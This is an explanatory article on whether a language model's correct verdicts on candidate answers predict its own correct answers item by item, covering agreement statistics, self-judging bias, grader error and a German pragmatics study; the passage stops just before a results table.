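# Whether correct judgments predict correct generation in language models

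## What does it mean for a correct judgment to predict a correct answer?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write answers to questions and assess answers written by people, other models or themselves. Developers use these assessments when they have a model check its own draft or grade another model's work. Researchers use them when they test a model's knowledge by having it approve or choose an answer, since a verdict is easier to score than free text. It therefore matters in practice how closely a model's success at assessing answers is related to its success at writing them.

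*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) illustrates the difference between answering and judging with the question "How old is the current king of France?" To answer, a model must detect the assumption that France has a king, reject it, and write a correction. A model judging the reply "There is no king of France" is already given the correction and only has to recognize that the reply challenges the question.

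An *item* is a single underlying question or case, such as the king of France, that an experimenter poses to a model in two ways, as generation and as judgment. *Generation* means producing an answer without being given one to assess. *Judgment* means giving a verdict on an existing answer, called the *candidate answer*, whoever wrote it. Generation and judgment are also called speaking and listening, or solving and verifying. A correct judgment can find fault with the candidate answer. For example, the correct verdict on "He is 52" is that it fails to challenge the false assumption that France has a king.

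Each item then has four possible outcomes.

| | The model itself answers that France has no king | The model itself gives an age |
|---|---|---|
| Its verdict on the candidate answer is correct | Both right | Only the judgment right |
| Its verdict on the candidate answer is wrong | Only the generation right | Both wrong |

The lower left box, where a model gives the right answer and then misjudges one, looks odd. Most of the intuitions discussed below amount to the claim that this box is empty or nearly empty.

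### Three questions that look like one

Suppose three imaginary models each face a hundred items, with candidate answers that the experimenters wrote. The boxes fill up as follows.

| Model | Both right | Only the judgment right | Only the generation right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| B | 48 | 32 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0 |

All three models in the table judge 80 items correctly and answer 60 correctly. They therefore have the same *generation-verification gap*, which is average judging accuracy minus average answering accuracy, here 20 points. They differ widely in *item-level consistency*, which is how closely correct judgments and correct answers go together across the same items. Model A answers 75% of the items it judged correctly and none of those it misjudged. Model B answers 60% of the items in both groups, so its correct judgments don't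 help predict which items it will answer correctly. Model C answers half of the items it judged correctly and all of those it misjudged. The *conditional difference* is the rate of correct answers on correctly judged items minus the rate on misjudged items, which is +75 points for Model A, 0 for Model B and −50 for Model C.

In actual models too, average scores can fail to show whether a correct judgment predicts a correct answer on the same item. Sieker and Zarrieß had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fill gaps in sentences with words such as "a" or "the" and also judge completed sentences. It judged 92% correctly and filled 67% of the gaps correctly, but it filled fewer gaps correctly on the items it judged correctly (64%) than on the few it misjudged (100%). On logic puzzles, its averages were nearly equal, at 47% for judging and 50% for generating, and correct judgments strongly predicted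 correct answers. It generated correct answers to 92% of the puzzles it judged correctly and 13.5% of those it misjudged.

A third quantity, *self-endorsement*, is the rate at which a model approves its own answers when asked to check them. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) starts from this definition, counting a model as consistent when it produces a response and then says that the response is correct. Self-endorsement doesn't measure accuracy, since a model that approves everything it writes scores 100% whether nine in ten of its answers are right or one in ten. It also can't be calculated for Models A, B and C from the table above, because those models were judging answers that people wrote.

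High average accuracy can also hide disagreement between two ways of testing the same model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' answers when they are asked which of two sentences or words is better with the probabilities the same models assign to the two. Because both methods mostly pick the right option, they would often agree even by chance. The study therefore uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts matches expected by chance, and finds that it is low even though accuracy is high.

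Whether a correct verdict predicts a correct answer is a question about the items within one model, so comparing whole models can't answer it. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) reports that models which generate better answers also tend to judge better, on every dataset tested, but warns that this does not settle how the two abilities relate. Similarly, strong students do better than weak ones in both French and physics, but this doesn't mean that a student who gets question seven right in one exam will get question seven right in the other.

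### Two expectations

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) states two expectations that people have about judging and generating. One is that a model that understood the flaws in its output could perhaps have avoided them, which suggests that correct judgments and correct answers should coincide. The other is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it, which suggests that a model should often be able to judge answers correctly even when it can't produce a correct one.

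The claim that judging is easier than answering conflicts to some degree with the claim that correct judgments predict correct answers. The easier judging is, the more items fall in the box "only the judgment right", and the less a correct judgment tells us about the answer. The two claims are compatible only in the pattern of Model A, where the model correctly judges every item it can answer, but also some it can't. In that pattern, a wrong judgment is more informative than a correct one because it guarantees a wrong answer.

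Differences in problem difficulty are another reason to expect correct judgments and correct answers to occur together. *Variation in Verification* (2025) finds that models accept correct solutions more reliably on easier problems. Models that reason at length before giving a verdict also reject wrong solutions more reliably on easier problems. Because models solve easier problems more often too, correct judgments and correct answers can be positively correlated across problems even if the model doesn't use its verdict, or the knowledge behind it, when it answers.

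### What human comprehension and memory suggest

Children usually understand words before they say them. D'Souza, D'Souza and colleagues (2026) note in *Explaining the Comprehension–Production Vocabulary Gap Through Neural Networks and Cross‐Syndrome Evidence* that comprehension stays ahead of production in adults, so clumsy articulation cannot fully explain the gap. Part of it comes from how the two abilities are tested. In a comprehension test, a child typically picks the right picture from a few, whereas to name a picture, the child has to find the right word among all the words they know. The size of the gap also varies. In the 2026 paper's data, 47 of 67 children with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition associated with weak visual and spatial skills, produced more words than expected for typically developing children with the same level of comprehension.

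Their parent questionnaire counted a word as produced only if the child also understood it, so no word could fall in the box "only the generation right". Parents in an older study, however, had described children with Williams syndrome who said many words they did not understand.

Grammar supplies better evidence that children can often produce correctly what they misunderstand. Cannizzaro and Hendriks (2020), in *Production Before Comprehension in the Emergence of Transitive Constructions*, describe two earlier experiments in which Dutch two-year-olds usually put subject and object in the right order when they spoke (85% and 81% of the time) but often got the roles wrong when they acted out such sentences with toys (59% and 62% correct). Sentences like "The car is pushing the cow" are hard for young children, who tend to assume that the animate noun is doing the pushing. Critics had blamed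 the poor comprehension on the demands of acting things out, so Cannizzaro and Hendriks had children choose between pictures. Two-year-olds still chose correctly only 54% of the time, and a separate test that tracked where they looked revealed no better understanding. The evidence on production is limited at this age, because only five of the fifteen two-year-olds gave enough usable sentences. Pronouns show a similar gap between use and understanding. According to *The Development of Temporal Concepts*, children use "him" and "her" from the age of two or three but usually lack an adult's understanding of them before six.

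The point about options also applies to language models. Flipping a coin gets half of all yes-or-no verdicts right and almost no free answers, so the format of the test gives judging some advantage, whoever takes it. The developmental explanation does not apply, because a model doesn't have to learn to control a tongue and has no separate organ for understanding. It produces its verdict word by word, through the same mechanism as its answers. In children, either comprehension or production can be ahead of the other, which is a reason to measure both in a model but doesn't help predict which will be ahead.

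People sometimes fail to recognise a name that they can recall, which some prominent theories of the 1970s implied was impossible. The opposite experience, recognising a name at once after failing to recall it, is more familiar. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, gave 54 students a list of 32 surnames, half of them belonging to famous people, and asked them to circle the famous ones. Later the students saw a first name and a short description of each famous person and had to supply the surname. They had failed to circle 53.4% of the surnames they recalled, and overall they recalled more names than they had recognised.

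Muter's explanation is that retrieval depends on the cue, and a first name with a description was a much better reminder of the person than a bare surname. This also applies to language models. A judgment prompt and a generation prompt are different cues, and either may be the better one for a given fact, so a failure under one prompt does not prove that the knowledge is missing. But Muter's result gives no reason to think that models store or retrieve names as people do, and the 53.4% figure comes from only sixteen surnames and one group of students.

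### The finished sudoku

The most influential reason for expecting judgment to be easier is that checking an answer can take less work than finding one. Solving a sudoku means trying many candidates against many constraints, while checking a finished grid only means reading along the rows, columns and boxes. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to proofs. It treats reasoning as a search for a path of valid deductions from premises to conclusion, so generation has to find a path, while verification only has to test the one it is given. The general form of this idea is the conjecture that P differs from NP, which holds that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly.

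The argument is sound for the problems it describes, but NP is by definition a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay that emphasizes the sudoku example, acknowledges that other tasks are different. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and testing a new diet takes years, even though proposing one takes a moment. A completed sudoku grid also contains everything needed to check it, while the answers to many factual questions do not. The sentence "The treaty was signed in 1648" contains no evidence of its own truth, so seeing it hardly helps a model that does not know the date.

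A language model may check answers badly even when checking takes little computation in principle. The complexity argument counts the steps a suitable procedure needs, and the model may not be following that procedure. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue that, to the extent that a model answers by something like approximate retrieval from its training text, the complexity of the task should be irrelevant to its performance. They had GPT-4, then a leading model, propose solutions to arithmetic puzzles, graph-colouring problems and planning problems, criticise them and try again. A short loop of code can check a colouring, but GPT-4's checking made results worse in almost all of the domains, largely because it rejected valid solutions. A reliable external checker in the same role improved results.

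GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer results give the sudoku argument more support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own solutions step by step, with human annotators as the standard. Except on a few problems, the models verified a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is easier than it sounds, because a checker that approves every step agrees with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its verification rate equals the solve rate. To exceed that rate, a model has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. The results are therefore evidence that the models can find errors, but an average doesn't show how judging and solving are related from one problem to the next.

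Training experiments suggest that judging and generating answers are related but distinct abilities. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate better solutions did not make it correspondingly better at checking them, even on the same task. Training only on self-verification did improve generation. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reached 65.6% on a standard set of mathematics problems after such training, 6 points more than after training on generation alone. If both abilities depended on a single skill, it should not matter so much which one the training targets.

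### What hangs on the answer

Much current thinking about supervising AI starts from the premise that answers are easier to judge than to produce. The talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* proposes this as a general principle. For example, people cannot reliably find the subtle bugs in a large program that a model has written, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can much more easily decide whether it is one. The proposal requires models that can judge correctly even when generation has failed.

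Someone reading a test score needs to know how likely a model is to answer correctly on an item it has judged correctly. Sieker and Zarrieß point out that many tests of how well models handle language in context consist of judgment tasks. A reader who takes the score as a sign of how the model will write assumes that correct judgments and correct answers occur together. Models A, B and C would get the same score on such a test, but a correctly judged item comes with a 75% chance of a correct answer for A and a chance no better than 50% for C.

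Suppose the verdicts in the table had been about the models' own answers. Model A would catch 20 of its 40 mistakes and reject none of its correct answers. Model C would catch all 40 of its mistakes but reject 20 correct answers. For a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one, C is the better checker, although its judgments are the worst guide to what it can write. Perfect item-level consistency would make a judgment test an excellent substitute for a generation test, but self-checking would be useless, because a model that judges correctly only where it has answered correctly accepts all its mistakes.

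## How is item-level consistency measured, and what distorts the figure?

Every measure of item-level consistency starts from four counts: items with both the judgment and the generation right (*a*), only the judgment right (*b*), only the generation right (*c*) and both wrong (*d*). If a model judges 160 of 200 items correctly and answers 100 correctly, knowing any one of the four counts is enough to work out the other three. For example, if *a* is 90, then *b* is 70, *c* is 10 and *d* is 30.

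The totals also limit *a*. It can't exceed 100, because the model gave only 100 correct answers. It can't fall below 60, because at most 40 of those answers can be on the 40 misjudged items. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026), a study of how compressing a model changes which questions it gets right, proves the general rule. If the two success rates are A and B, the share of items where both are right lies between A + B − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of A and B.

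| | *a* = 60 | *a* = 80 | *a* = 90 | *a* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judgment right (*b*) | 100 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Only the generation right (*c*) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Both wrong (*d*) | 0 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Raw agreement | 30% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Conditional difference (points) | −62.5 | 0 | +31.25 | +62.5 |
| Phi coefficient | −0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
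| Odds ratio | 0 | 1 | 3.9 | infinite |

### The measures

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which judgment and generation succeed together or fail together:

raw agreement = (a + d) / n

The share of items on which judgment and generation agree is always defined, but it is high whenever both success rates are high. Two unrelated processes with success rates A and B will agree by chance on a share AB + (1 − A)(1 − B) of items. With success rates of 80% and 50%, that is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 50%. For a model that judges and answers 95% of items correctly, it is 90.5%. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) encountered this problem in *Beyond accuracy* when they compared the mistakes of image-recognition networks with those of people.

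*Cohen's kappa* removes the chance part and rescales what remains:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) give a concrete interpretation of kappa for two processes with equal success rates. A kappa of 0.4 would result if one process copied the other's outcome on 40% of items and succeeded or failed independently on the rest. They also show that kappa is undefined if both success rates are 100% and 0 if only one is.

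Unequal success rates cap kappa well before that point. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives the limit in an appendix. Agreement can't exceed 1 minus the gap between the two rates, so for a gap of *g*, kappa can't exceed (1 − g)² / (1 + g²). With the example's 30-point gap, the cap is about 0.45 for the most favourable pair of rates and 0.4 for 80% and 50%. A low kappa between judging and generating may therefore result only from a large generation-verification gap.

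The *conditional difference*, which Sieker and Zarrieß use, has this formula:

conditional difference = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

If *a* is 100, the model correctly answers 62.5% of the items it judged correctly and none of the 40 it misjudged, a difference of 62.5 points. That difference applies when predicting whether an answer is correct from whether the verdict was. Predicting verdicts from answers gives a difference of 40 points with the same counts, because the model correctly judged 100% of the items it answered correctly and 60% of those it answered incorrectly.

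Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a statistic of the same form, Youden's J, for choosing among judges, because a difference between two within-group rates doesn't depend on how large the groups are. If a researcher with *a* = 100 randomly discarded half the misjudged items, the conditional difference would stay at 62.5 points, while the phi coefficient would drop from 0.5 to about 0.4.

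The *phi coefficient* is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a critical comparison of agreement statistics, gives the formula:

phi = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(a + c)(b + d)(c + d))

Phi is the same whether judgment is used to predict generation or the reverse. Its square is the product of the two conditional differences, one in each direction, so with *a* = 100, phi is √(0.625 × 0.4) = 0.5. Phi is undefined when a model gets everything right, or everything wrong, in either role. Olivier and Bell (2013), in *Effect Sizes for 2×2 Contingency Tables*, stress that phi can reach 1 only if the two totals match. With 160 correct judgments and 100 correct answers, its maximum is 0.5. A reader used to correlations would think 0.5 a moderate association, even though no misjudged item has a correct answer. Dividing phi by its maximum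 corrects for this, but Olivier and Bell relay a warning against trusting the result when the totals are far apart.

They prefer the *odds ratio*, ad / bc, which the totals do not cap. If *a* is 90, the odds of a correct answer are 90 to 70 on correctly judged items and 10 to 30 on misjudged ones, and the first odds are 3.9 times the second. The weakness of the odds ratio is that a single empty box sends it to zero or infinity. With *a* = 100 it is infinite, and it would be just as infinite if the model had misjudged two items instead of 40. Statisticians often add half an item to every box, which turns infinity into 135, a number that owes much to the choice of a half. (Where a model's probabilities are available, researchers can correlate log-odds and avoid yes-or-no outcomes altogether.)

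The conditional difference is the most useful of these figures for assessing how well a correct judgment predicts correct generation, provided that the number of misjudged items is reported with it. When a model misjudges nothing, there is no rate for misjudged items to subtract. Sieker and Zarrieß print a dash for Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that correctly judged every sentence with "a", "the" or a similar word. When a model misjudges four items, one more or one fewer correct answer among them changes the result by 25 percentage points. If the model answers one of the four correctly, a 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 5% to 70%.

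Even 40 misjudged items leave much uncertainty. With *a* = 90, the interval around +31 points runs from about +16 to +47. Klein and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which works for any of these measures. A program draws 200 items at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping each item's two outcomes together, then recalculates the measure. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In their simulations, intervals for kappa were still about 0.2 wide with 400 items, and the bootstrapped values were too low when performance was near perfect.

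### When a model judges its own answers

If a model judges its own answers and approves all of them, its judgments are right on exactly the items it answered correctly. In the example, this gives 100 items where both the answer and the judgment are right, 100 where both are wrong, and none where only one is right. Phi is 1 and the conditional difference is +100 points, even though the model can't tell a right answer from a wrong one when judging. If it rejects all of its answers, its judgments are right on only the 100 items it answered wrongly, so phi is −1 and the conditional difference is −100 points.

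The same reasoning applies to less extreme judges. Let *s* be the share of right answers that the judge approves and *t* the share of wrong answers that it rejects. When a model judges its own work, *s* is also its rate of correct judgments on items it answered correctly, and *t* is the rate on items it answered wrongly. Correct judgment and correct generation are therefore positively correlated across items when *s* is larger than *t*, uncorrelated when the two are equal, and negatively correlated when *t* is larger. But *s* − *t* measures the judge's lean towards approval, whereas its ability to tell right from wrong is *s* + *t* − 1, known as Youden's J.

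If the verdicts in the table concern the model's own answers, the columns differ only in this lean:

| | *a* = 60 | *a* = 80 | *a* = 90 | *a* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved (*s*) | 60% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Wrong answers rejected (*t*) | 100% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Ability to tell them apart (*s* + *t* − 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Conditional difference (points) | −62.5 | 0 | +31.25 | +62.5 |

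Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone, separates the two quantities in a similar way. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies it to language models that have to decide when to act. The formulas use the hit rate H, here *s*, and the false-alarm rate FA, here 1 − *t*:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

criterion = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z converts a rate into a distance on the normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a negative criterion means a bias towards approval. Going from *a* = 80 to *a* = 90 raises d′ only slightly, from 1.68 to 1.81, but moves the criterion from 0 to −0.38. The formulas fail for rates of exactly 0% or 100%, so the outer columns would need a small adjustment first.

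Psychologists who study metacognition have long dealt with this problem. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) describes a person who is too shy to give any answer a high confidence rating, however well they can judge its accuracy. The paper starts with a table that pairs correctness with confidence. The equivalent table for a model pairs whether its answer is correct with whether it approves that answer. This table is better for measuring self-judgment because a model that approves everything gets an undefined phi coefficient instead of a perfect one.

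Phi still depends on how readily the judge approves answers, so Fleming and Lau favour measures based on graded confidence. One is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure removes the effect of readiness to approve but not of task difficulty, since the same person appears more self-aware on an easier task. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* lists task performance among the nuisance variables to remove, along with response bias and a general tendency towards high or low confidence.

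Language models mostly lean towards approval when they judge answers. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Most judges approved over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected under 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy was high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. If the model with 100 right and 100 wrong answers approved 96% of the right ones and rejected 25% of the wrong ones, its conditional difference would be +74 points, but its ability to tell right from wrong would be 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

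A judge's tendency to accept answers also depends on its prompt. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that assessed answers to questions about videos and had example verdicts in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86% and 83% of answers on two datasets, 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more than the human consensus. Examples that were mostly rejections had almost no effect. Changing the examples could therefore raise a model's apparent consistency on its own answers without improving its judgment.

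### When another model wrote the candidate answers

Having a model judge answers from another source removes the direct link between the candidate answer and the model's own generation, but an indirect link remains. Suppose another model answers 160 of the 200 items correctly, including 90 of the 100 that the first model can answer. If the first model approves every answer, it judges 160 items correctly and the table shows *a* = 90, with a conditional difference of +31 points. This difference reflects only that the two models find some of the same items easy. If the first model rejects every answer, it judges only 40 items correctly, and the difference becomes −31 points.

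*Do Before You Judge* deals with this through a *partial correlation*. For each item it records whether the judge's own generation is correct (G), whether its judgment is correct (J) and whether the candidate answer is correct (A). The partial correlation removes from G and J whatever a straight-line relation to A can account for:

r(G, J given A) = [r(G, J) − r(G, A) × r(J, A)] / √([1 − r(G, A)²] × [1 − r(J, A)²])

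Each *r* on the right-hand side is a phi coefficient. If judgment and generation correlate at 0.25, and the candidate's correctness correlates at 0.25 with generation and 0.6 with judgment, the partial correlation is 0.13. About half of the apparent association therefore came from the candidate's correctness. Most of the partial correlations in *Do Before You Judge* are below 0.3.

The partial correlation formula divides by zero if the judge approves everything, because J and A are then identical. This is reasonable, since such verdicts carry no information. The formula also divides by zero if the model judges its own answers, because G and A are then identical, so the partial correlation can't be computed in a study of self-judgment.

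A single figure also combines approvals of right candidates with rejections of wrong ones, and the two may behave differently. For example, a model might approve whatever sounds familiar and also answer familiar questions best. Its correct verdicts on right candidates would then tend to occur with correct answers of its own, but its correct verdicts on wrong candidates would tend to occur with wrong answers, because it rejects only what is unfamiliar. Averaging the two can produce a figure near zero and hide both effects. It is safer to calculate the conditional difference separately for right and wrong candidates, and to credit the model with judging correctness only if both differences are positive.

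Splitting items by whether the judge answered them correctly itself requires enough items in each group. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the eleven models in *Do Before You Judge* failed so few questions themselves that their judging scores on those questions ranged from 0 to 91 out of 100. The paper left this dataset out of its finer comparison. When candidate answers occur naturally, right ones come mostly from easy items and wrong ones from hard items, so the right and wrong candidates belong to different questions.

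The remedy is to show the judge a right and a wrong candidate for every item, in separate prompts, and to count the item as correctly judged only if the judge approves the right one and rejects the wrong one. A judge that approves everything or rejects everything then scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores 25% on average. A strong bias toward approving or rejecting still lowers the score. For example, a judge that approves 99% of right candidates but rejects only 20% of wrong ones can judge at most 20% of items correctly.

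Class balance also matters when choosing a judge. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on a test set in which 8.3% of responses broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, while the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, although it misses far more violations. When each judge's two rates are averaged, the first scores higher, 81% to 75%.

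The score depends partly on who writes the wrong candidates. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote the flawed answers to 200 questions while everything else stayed the same. GPT-4o rated the new errors as about equally subtle, yet the scores of seven judges fell, with an average shift of 17.8 points. The ranking of the judges hardly changed. A figure such as "160 of 200 judged correctly" therefore depends on the candidates as well as the model, and using wrong candidates from several authors makes it less arbitrary.

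None of this removes *shared difficulty*, the tendency of easy items to be easy in both roles. Suppose 100 of the 200 items are easy and 100 are hard. The model judges all the easy items correctly and answers 75 correctly. It judges 60 of the hard items correctly and answers 25 correctly. Judging and answering are unrelated among the hard items, since the model correctly answers 15 of the 60 it judged correctly and 10 of the 40 it misjudged, a quarter in each case. Together, the two groups give *a* = 90 and a conditional difference of +31 points, the same table as the judge with the rubber stamp.

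Differences in item difficulty distort the figure when it is used to argue that a verdict and an answer draw on the same knowledge, because difficulty could explain the consistency instead. Difficulty is still useful for predicting which items a model will get right. Geirhos and colleagues similarly point out that two systems using the same strategy must make similar errors, but that similar errors don't prove they share a strategy. The remedy is to compare items within narrow bands of difficulty. Other models' success rates are a suitable measure of difficulty, since grouping items by the tested model's own results would make the groups depend on the outcome being studied.

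### Guesses, unreadable replies and grading mistakes

Some correct judgments are lucky guesses. If 40 of 200 verdicts are wrong and all 40 were 50/50 guesses, then about 40 other guesses were right, and only about 120 of the 160 correct judgments reflect knowledge. The model should answer the items it guessed right correctly about as often as the items it guessed wrong. With *a* = 100, it answers none of the 40 items it guessed wrong correctly, so it presumably does no better on the 40 it guessed right, and all 100 correct answers belong to the 120 items it could judge. Without guessing, the conditional difference would be 83 points instead of 62.5.

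Correct generations also include lucky guesses when the model only has to choose between "a" and "the". Requiring the model to judge both a right and a wrong candidate correctly halves the success rate of pure guessing, and free-form answers lower it further. The arithmetic above assumes that an unsure model picks each option with equal probability, so it does not apply to a model that favours one.

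Models also give replies that a scoring program can't parse, such as an essay where the prompt demanded one word. Counting these as wrong can create apparent consistency where there was none. For example, the conditional difference is zero when *a* = 80, but it rises to +17 points if we add 20 long items on which the model breaks the format in both roles, because all 20 are counted as "both wrong".

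The effect can be much larger. Sieker and Zarrieß report a conditional difference of +59.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on logic puzzles, with a warning about the model's formatting failures. Only nine of its 180 verdicts (5%) were readable. Its judging accuracy was also 5%, so all nine were correct, and the 171 "misjudged" puzzles are those with unreadable verdicts. The model correctly answered 8 of the 9 puzzles with readable verdicts and 50 of the other 171, which gives the +59.6 points. Because the first group is so small, the 95% interval for its rate runs from about 57% to 98%.

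Dropping unreadable replies can also distort results. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of the knowledge behind early reading and writing, the small model Qwen3-1.7B got 52 of its 97 readable English replies right. A fallback procedure recovered another 40 replies, of which only 15 were right, so the model's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 48.9%. The procedure did not lower the accuracy of better models.

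In Jain and colleagues' study, 9.7% of verdicts were unusable at first. They mapped stray labels such as "incorrect" onto the expected ones and matched up misaligned feedback, which reduced the share to 3.5%. When a majority vote of the 14 judges was used to estimate how much of a model's feedback was valid, the largest error fell from 14.8% to 4.8%. Researchers should therefore set the repair rules in advance, report how many replies stay unreadable in each role, and calculate the result twice, once counting those items as wrong and once excluding them.

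Free answers need a grader, often another language model, and graders make mistakes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out the effect on a success rate. If the true rate is θ, and the grader passes a share q₁ of right answers and fails a share q₀ of wrong ones, then:

measured rate = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

In the two groups of items with *a* = 100, a grader that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of answer lowers the measured rate on correctly judged items from 62.5% to 60% and raises the rate on misjudged items from 0% to 10%. The conditional difference shrinks from 62.5 to 50 points, and the odds ratio falls from infinity to 13.5. Measured generation accuracy stays at exactly 50%, so the overall average does not reveal the distortion.

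Solving the equation for θ corrects the error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates q₁ and q₀ from a sample of answers that people have also graded, and gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Item-level consistency needs separate corrections for correctly judged and misjudged items, because a grader may be more lenient with one group.

Using the tested model as its own grader is especially risky. Suppose a model has learned that a treaty dates from 1658, when the correct year is 1648. It rejects 1648 when judging that candidate and writes 1658 when asked for the date. Both responses are wrong, but the model would grade its own answer as correct, and the item would be counted as "only the generation right".

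### One attempt or many

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each item correctly in one half of a test and a 20% chance in the other half. Across the items, the correlation between one attempt and a second is then only 0.36. If the model judges every item in the easier half correctly and misjudges the rest, the correlation between correct judgment and correct generation is only 0.6 with one attempt per item, but 0.92 with the average of ten.

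The obvious remedy for relying on a single attempt per item is to repeat both tasks several times. The correlation between repeated attempts at the same task then shows how much agreement between the two tasks one could expect at best. Sieker and Zarrieß switched off the randomness for the open models, which makes the results reproducible but still records only one attempt per item.

Repeating a prompt removes noise but not bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), two small models rated each response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical ratings for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%, but LLaMA agreed less with human ratings. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured the correlation between errors in votes from the same model. For Qwen3 models it was between 0.94 and 0.97, so a majority vote can correct few errors. Repeated prompts should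 therefore vary the wording, the order of options and the candidates. Confidence intervals must then group all attempts at the same item, because ten attempts at each of 20 items provide less information than one attempt at each of 200.

A model can even give the same response again and again without taking the item into account. Huynh (2026), in *Consistency Without Alignment*, points out that a model which picks one of two options 93% of the time, whatever the question, will repeat its choice in 0.93² + 0.07² = 87% of cases. His measure, *excess*, subtracts this habit:

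excess = share of items with the same choice under two option orders − share expected from the model's overall preferences

The correction resembles the one in Cohen's kappa, but it compares two responses to the same task. A judge that called 93% of candidates correct regardless of their content would repeat 87% of its verdicts by chance, so its agreement above chance would be zero.

Huynh tested seven small open models on a task from a board game. The model is given a secret pair of objects, such as a grapefruit and a faucet, and must choose a phrase from a fixed menu, such as "about the size of a football", to help a partner identify the pair. Because there are few phrases and possible pairs, Huynh could calculate how much each phrase would help the partner and how well random choice would do. Scoring each model's preferences in three ways gave 21 results on 125 items. Excess was positive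 in all 21, ranging from 0.024 to 0.260, so the choices did depend on the item. Yet in eight of the 21, including the one with the third-highest excess, the chosen phrases did not help the partner detectably more than random ones.

The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and only questions about size showed the pattern, so the eight-in-21 figure is weak evidence about larger models. Whatever the figure is for those models, positive excess rules out a fixed habit. But a model may still be responding consistently to an irrelevant feature of the item, which only a comparison with the right answers can detect.

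Huynh also tried the usual multiple-choice format, in which the model replies with a letter. When he shuffled the options, the models chose the same option no more often than chance in any of the 32 combinations of model, question type and label style. In eleven of them, the model picked the same letter every time. A judgment test with lettered options can therefore measure a preference for a letter, so each item should be shown with its options in more than one order before the model's judgment is added to the four counts.

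## Do correct judgments predict appropriate use of language?

Sieker and Zarrieß (Findings of ACL 2026) compared judging and generating item by item in 14 models, none newer than 2025, and conclude that the two abilities are only weakly aligned. They tested pragmatics, the side of language use that depends on context, such as noticing what a question takes for granted. Each model received 504 prompts on word choice, 180 on deduction and, if it took that task, 990 on false presuppositions.

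The false presuppositions are assumptions built into German political questions. One question asks whether voters found out that the AfD, a far-right party, is in favour of Ukraine joining the EU. The party is not in favour, so an appropriate reply corrects the assumption. Sieker and Zarrieß took the replies from two earlier studies, whose annotators had labelled each one as accepting the assumption, rejecting it or unclear. Generation counts as correct if the reply rejects the assumption. In the judging task, a model receives the question, the false assumption and a reply, and has to choose the same label as the human annotators. The prompt states which assumption is false, so the judge doesn't need the knowledge of the AfD that the first model needed to write an appropriate reply.

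The word-choice items are short German stories about fruit. In one, Jan's mother buys a pear and two bananas, and the appropriate wording is that Jan receives "a banana" but "the pear", because there is only one pear. Other items contrast "both" with "all". The model generates by filling a gap with one of two words given in the prompt, and judges by deciding whether a completed sentence is appropriate.

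In the deduction task, a few statements describe which coloured marbles are in a box, for instance that there is either a white marble or a gray one, but not both. The judge gives a one-word answer, without explanation, on whether a conclusion follows. The generator must supply a missing colour so that the conclusion follows.

### Correcting a false assumption

The false-presupposition task includes only three models because the earlier studies had human labels only for those models' replies. The table gives average accuracy in both roles and the conditional difference. "Scenarios" and "Claims" are the two datasets.

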